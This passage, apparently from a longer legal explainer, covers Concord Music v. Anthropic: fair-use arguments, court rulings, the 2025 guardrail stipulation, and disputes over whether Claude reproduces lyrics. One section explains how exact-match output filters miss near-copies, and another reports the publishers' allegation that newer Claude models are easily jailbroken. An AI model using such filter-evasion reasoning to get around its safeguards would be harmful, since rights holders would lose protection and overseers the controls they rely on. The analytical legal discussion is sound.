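The publishers reply that they need only show likely harm if conduct like Anthropic's became widespread. Precedent supports them, which limits the value of evidence about Claude alone. A single chatbot that rarely gives out lyrics may do no measurable damage, but licensed sites would have little reason to pay for lyrics if every chatbot and search engine gave them out without a license. The publishers seem to have the better argument on verbatim lyrics.

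The publishers have a harder task with new lyrics that copy nothing. They argue market dilution, in which machine-written songs compete with human ones for listeners and money. They explain that services such as Spotify divide a fixed pool of royalties according to each song's share of streams. If AI-written songs took 1 percent of the streams, everyone else's share of the pool would fall by 1 percent. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria endorsed the theory and predicted that dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor", although the plaintiffs in that case had too little evidence to win.

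Anthropic says that Universal, one of the publishers' own groups, told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". This is the most awkward of Anthropic's evidence for the publishers. A loss can be real and still be too small to be material to a company of Universal's size, and the statement doesn't rule out future harm. But the publishers also say that AI-generated songs are already crowding streaming platforms and charts, and the statement makes it harder to argue that this is doing serious damage.

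The publishers also need to connect the harm to Claude, which writes lyrics but does not sing or record them. At the October 2026 hearing, their lawyer Matt Oppenheim said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, EconoTimes reports. Lee asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported the claim that demand for the publishers' works was under threat. The number of requests is only a partial answer, because it doesn't show how many of the lyrics became released songs or replaced a human songwriter's work. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, argued that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model.

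The publishers also claim lost training fees, and say they have licensed works to AI companies including Udio and Klay Vision. Anthropic replies that the publishers can't claim a market for training licenses. The publishers' argument is partly circular, since Anthropic owed a fee only if its copying was not fair use, though the deals show that some AI companies are willing to pay.

### What has the court decided?

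Lee has ruled on whether several of the publishers' claims could proceed, but not on whether Anthropic infringed. The publishers originally also alleged contributory infringement, meaning that Anthropic knowingly helped Claude's users infringe, and vicarious infringement, meaning that it profited from infringement by users that it could have stopped.

Lee dismissed both claims in March 2025 but let the publishers amend them. According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might prompt Claude for lyrics, which was not enough to establish that any user had infringed. The publishers added allegations about actual users, and in October 2025 Lee allowed the claims to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. According to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025), she held that the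 new complaint plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to create song lyrics.

The publishers then moved to drop both claims in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its summary judgment brief. Anthropic asked for judgment on them anyway. Partly because of this change, Lee paused the case for 90 days and moved the hearing from July to October, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026).

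Dropping the claims is risky for the publishers. If Lee decides that users, not Anthropic, caused the output copies, the publishers will have no claim left that holds Anthropic responsible for its users' actions.

A separate claim concerns copyright management information, such as a song's title, its writer's name and the copyright notice. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from removing this information if they know that doing so will help to conceal infringement. The publishers allege that Anthropic chose a text-extraction algorithm called "Newspaper" because it removed more of this information than the alternatives, so that Claude would not output it. Lee held in October 2025 that the publishers had alleged enough for the claim to proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb.

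The publishers need evidence at summary judgment, and Anthropic argued in April 2026 that after almost two years they had "not identified a single work in suit" from which it removed the information, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026). In September, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of similar claims over an AI coding model in *Doe v. GitHub*. Anthropic cited the decision to Lee the next day, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Ninth Circuit precedent binds Lee, so this may be the publishers' weakest remaining claim.

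Outside groups filed briefs on both sides. The Recording Industry Association of America and other music bodies supported the publishers. Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Authors Guild and associations of book and news publishers did too, arguing that the law does not allow Anthropic to copy human-authored works systematically without permission. Anthropic's supporters included technology trade groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a group of copyright professors, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, whose author took part in one of the professors' briefs.

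Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at the hearing on 21 October 2026, Lee appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics was fair use, and said that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use too. The publishers had argued the opposite in their motion, comparing Claude's mashups to unlicensed commercial remixes. Lee also wondered how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case.

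She was less sympathetic to Anthropic at a hearing in the same case on 30 October, where she called its fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360. Her complaint about the categories of output came at the same hearing. Lee's remarks at the two hearings are compatible, because a judge can believe that training, or a mashup, may be fair use and still want to know whether Anthropic claims the same for a complete lyric.

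BMG, Sony and Warner Chappell have since sued Anthropic over lyrics too. A federal judge in California dismissed claims in the Concord publishers' second suit on 4 November but allowed them to amend, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. News outlets had reported no summary judgment ruling in the original case by early December 2026.

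## What did the January 2025 guardrail agreement require?

Under an agreement that Judge Lee signed on 2 January 2025, Anthropic must keep the guardrails it already had against infringing output from Claude and apply similar ones to future models. The parties wrote the agreement, called a stipulation, and the judge made it a court order without ruling on the issue. It does not limit the texts Anthropic may use for training.

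### The publishers' two requests

The agreement arose from the publishers' motion for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while a case is undecided. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order (usually harm that money can't compensate for later), and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour granting it.

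In November 2023 the publishers asked the court to make Anthropic put effective guardrails on Claude's output and stop using their lyrics to train future models. Both requests covered every song they owned or controlled, not just the 500 on their list.

Anthropic answered in January 2024 that the guardrail request was moot because it had built more guardrails since the complaint. It said it had told the publishers about this work before they filed the motion and had offered to cover everything they claimed to own. By Anthropic's account, the publishers replied that their catalog was constantly changing, then pointed to a public list of song titles that did not include the lyrics.

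The Tennessee court transferred the case to California without deciding the motion. The publishers renewed it on 1 August 2024 but asked for less. According to a client alert by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2025), they now wanted Anthropic only to "maintain its already-implemented guardrails", although in their view these "appear far from perfect". Anthropic had little reason to refuse, because it had told the court that the new measures would stay in place indefinitely.

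Judge Lee heard argument on 25 November 2024 and strongly recommended that the parties agree on the guardrails, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"*. The parties filed an agreement on 30 December, and Lee signed it on 2 January 2025.

### What the agreement says

Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) defines the guardrails as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs". The publishers did not concede that the measures work, and the stipulation does not describe them.

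Anthropic must maintain these guardrails in its current models and products. When it introduces a new language model or product, it must apply guardrails "on text input and output" consistent with the existing ones. "Input" here must mean what users type, because a later clause leaves the dispute over training open. The publishers often use the word elsewhere to mean training data.

Anthropic may change or improve the guardrails as long as it does not "materially diminish" their efficacy. The agreement doesn't specify a success rate or a test. If the publishers claimed that an update had weakened the guardrails, they would need evidence of how well the old version worked.

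At any time while the case is pending, the publishers may notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are failing. A notice can concern output that reproduces all or part of their lyrics or creates a derivative work from their songs. It can cover any composition they own or control, including those not at issue in the lawsuit.

Anthropic must then respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate in good faith. After the investigation, Anthropic must give them a detailed written answer that either identifies when and how it will address the problem or states clearly that it does not intend to. The agreement therefore lets Anthropic investigate and then decline to act, although Levy (2024), in *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools*, reported that a notice "requires Anthropic's direct intervention".

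If Anthropic declines, the publishers can ask the court to step in on an expedited basis. Anthropic accepted the court's jurisdiction over any dispute about the agreement, and the court may enforce it "by all lawful and appropriate means". The agreement is stronger than a private promise because a judge can hold a party in contempt for disobeying an order.

Neither side admitted liability, fault or wrongdoing, and both remained free to argue the rest of the case. The agreement also superseded the parties' earlier negotiations on the subject, so the publishers could not easily rely on Anthropic's 2023 offer of broader guardrails.

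Formally, Lee denied the guardrail request as moot. Quinn Emanuel still called the order "an interim victory for the Publishers", which seems fair, though the victory was small. The publishers got an enforceable commitment from Anthropic to keep its existing measures, and a way to complain about them.

### The request about training

Lee denied the remaining request on 25 March 2025, finding it too vague to enforce. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025), the publishers could not explain how many songs it would cover, and Lee called its scope "elusive and poorly defined". The law firm Loeb & Loeb explains that the request might have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including songs the publishers had yet to acquire, and that Anthropic would have had no clear way to find out which works were covered.

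She also found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. They had argued that Claude damaged their reputation by leaving out songwriters' names and mixing their lyrics with other text. Lee wrote that this harm appeared "largely related to Claude's outputs" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, 2025), and that the stipulation had already resolved the part of the motion about output. Settling that part weakened the rest of the publishers' motion, because most of their evidence of reputational harm came from what Claude wrote.

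The publishers' evidence of economic harm was also weak. According to Loeb & Loeb, they did not show that they had lost deals or received worse terms in their existing licensing business, and Lee considered their claims about the new market for AI training licenses speculative. She concluded that money could compensate for any harm. Anthropic had made this argument in 2024, noting that the publishers routinely license their lyrics at prices set "down to the penny".

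The publishers had not shown irreparable harm, so Lee did not consider whether they were likely to win. She therefore expressed no view on whether training on lyrics is fair use. Claims Journal (2025) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the rejection of a "disruptive and amorphous request", while the publishers said they were still very confident in their wider case.

### How the guardrails work

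Anthropic has said little in public about its guardrails. In its 2024 filing, it mentions limits on the kinds of output Claude can generate, training Claude to recognize and avoid output that might infringe, and "other approaches". The details are in a declaration by Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the filing's account of the measures added after the lawsuit began is redacted in the public version.

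AI developers generally have four ways to reduce copying, and each works at a different stage:

- They can remove duplicate texts from the training data. This reduces memorization itself, but removing duplicates of a lyric is difficult when hundreds of websites print it with different headings, chords and advertisements around it.
- They can train the model to refuse, which produced at least some of the refusals that the publishers saw in 2023.
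- They can give the model standing instructions, which it receives along with each user's prompt. Instructions are quick to change, but the model may not follow them every time.
- They can run a filter, a separate program that checks the prompt or the answer and can block it.

Anthropic says it has removed duplicates and trained Claude to avoid infringing output. The agreement refers to guardrails on "text input and output," which suggests that Anthropic also checks prompts and answers, but the public documents do not describe how.

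A filter blocks an answer after the model has generated it, so it doesn't change the model's parameters or remove the text memorized in them. Training a model to refuse can also leave memorized text in place, as Ahmed and colleagues showed when they extracted a *Harry Potter* novel from Claude.

The surest way to remove a memorized lyric is to train a new model without it, which is roughly what the publishers wanted for future models. Anthropic told the court that this would be very expensive, but the cost is redacted in the public version of its filing. Retraining also differs legally from guardrails on output, which would not remove an infringing copy if a US court decided that a model's parameters can contain one.

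The simplest filters look for a run of words that exactly matches a stored text, so they can miss a nearly identical copy. Suppose a filter blocks any answer with 50 matching words in a row, and Claude gets every 40th word wrong. The answer would be 97.5 percent identical to the lyric, but its longest exact match would be 39 words, so the filter wouldn't block it. Different versions of a song cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A filter loaded with the publishers' text of "I Will Survive" would find a mismatch in the line that Gloria Gaynor later changed.

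Shortening the run to five words would catch more copies but would also block a lot of legitimate writing. A better filter measures how similar two texts are overall, so it can catch copies with small changes. It still needs a threshold, and a strict one will sometimes block a lawful quotation or parody.

Any filter of this kind also needs the lyrics to compare against, which may be why Anthropic complained that the publishers had sent only titles. A title helps the filter detect a direct request for a song, but it is much less useful for finding the song's words in an answer.

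### Did the guardrails come before or after the lawsuit?

In their 2026 motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers refer to Anthropic's "after-the-fact adoption of copyright 'guardrails'". According to PayAuthors, the publishers say Anthropic added the guardrails only after they sued. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had "always had guardrails" against copying, and said in April 2026 that it had long used them and later strengthened them.

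Claude refused one of the publishers' own requests for "I Will Survive", which contradicts the publishers if they mean that Anthropic had no guardrails before October 2023. But Anthropic agrees that it added more protection after the complaint, and the earlier guardrails can't have been very strong if Claude gave the lyrics to "Roar" when simply asked for them. Anthropic called the earlier guardrails "generally quite effective" but conceded that "some shorter texts may slip through", which is a significant exception here because song lyrics are short.

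The timing of the guardrails matters because the publishers want to show that Anthropic could have prevented the copying and chose not to. Within three months of the complaint, Anthropic announced the new guardrails in court and said that nobody should now be able to repeat what the publishers had done. If Anthropic could build them that quickly, it could probably have built them before it released Claude 2. The publishers also cite an internal memo from August 2023, which said that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT", according to Music Business Worldwide. The memo is good evidence that people at Anthropic knew about memorization about two months before the lawsuit, but not that they knew how often users received lyrics.

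Anthropic replies that the publishers were slow to object, saying that they or their agents obtained lyrics from Claude as early as June 2023 but told the company nothing until they sued four months later. That is a fair criticism of their claim to need urgent relief, but a weaker answer to the charge that Anthropic should have tested for such an obvious problem itself.

The guardrails helped the publishers in October 2025, when Lee allowed their claims about users' infringement to proceed and treated the guardrails as a sign that Anthropic knew users were getting lyrics. She had not decided whether the allegations were true, so Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* went too far in reporting that she had ruled that the guardrails "prove" this knowledge. The agreement's clause on admissions did not prevent this use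 of the guardrails, because it covers the stipulation and what the parties did in connection with it, not the existence of guardrails.

### The claim that Claude still reproduces lyrics

In their second lawsuit, filed in January 2026, the publishers alleged that the guardrails still fail. They said newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, continue to generate infringing lyrics and that users can easily bypass the models' safeguards ("jailbreak" them), according to IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic Alleging Mass Torrenting*.

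Anthropic answered on 3 August 2026 that the complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). It also noted that the publishers acknowledged that Anthropic had "refined and expanded" its guardrails, according to MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers still can't show copyright infringement in US case* (2026). The publishers still cite the "American Pie" test from 2023, but Anthropic's objection was that they had given no example for any of the 20,517 works in the new suit, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026).

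Anthropic's motion challenged only the claims about output and copyright management information, so the claims the court dismissed in that suit on 4 November probably included the allegation that Claude still reproduces lyrics. Such a dismissal would mean that the publishers had not alleged enough, but it would not show that the guardrails work.

The missing examples are still a weakness, because the publishers' investigators can test Claude at any time. BMG has the same problem in its own suit. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic says that all six of BMG's examples come from the Concord investigator's 2023 declaration, and that BMG itself describes the guardrails on later models as stronger. Lee will hear Anthropic's motion to dismiss on 24 February 2027.

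The Anthropic customer records produced in the first case end in March 2024, so they can't show whether the current guardrails work. They could show whether the guardrails added after the complaint made a difference, but neither side appears to have published a before-and-after comparison.
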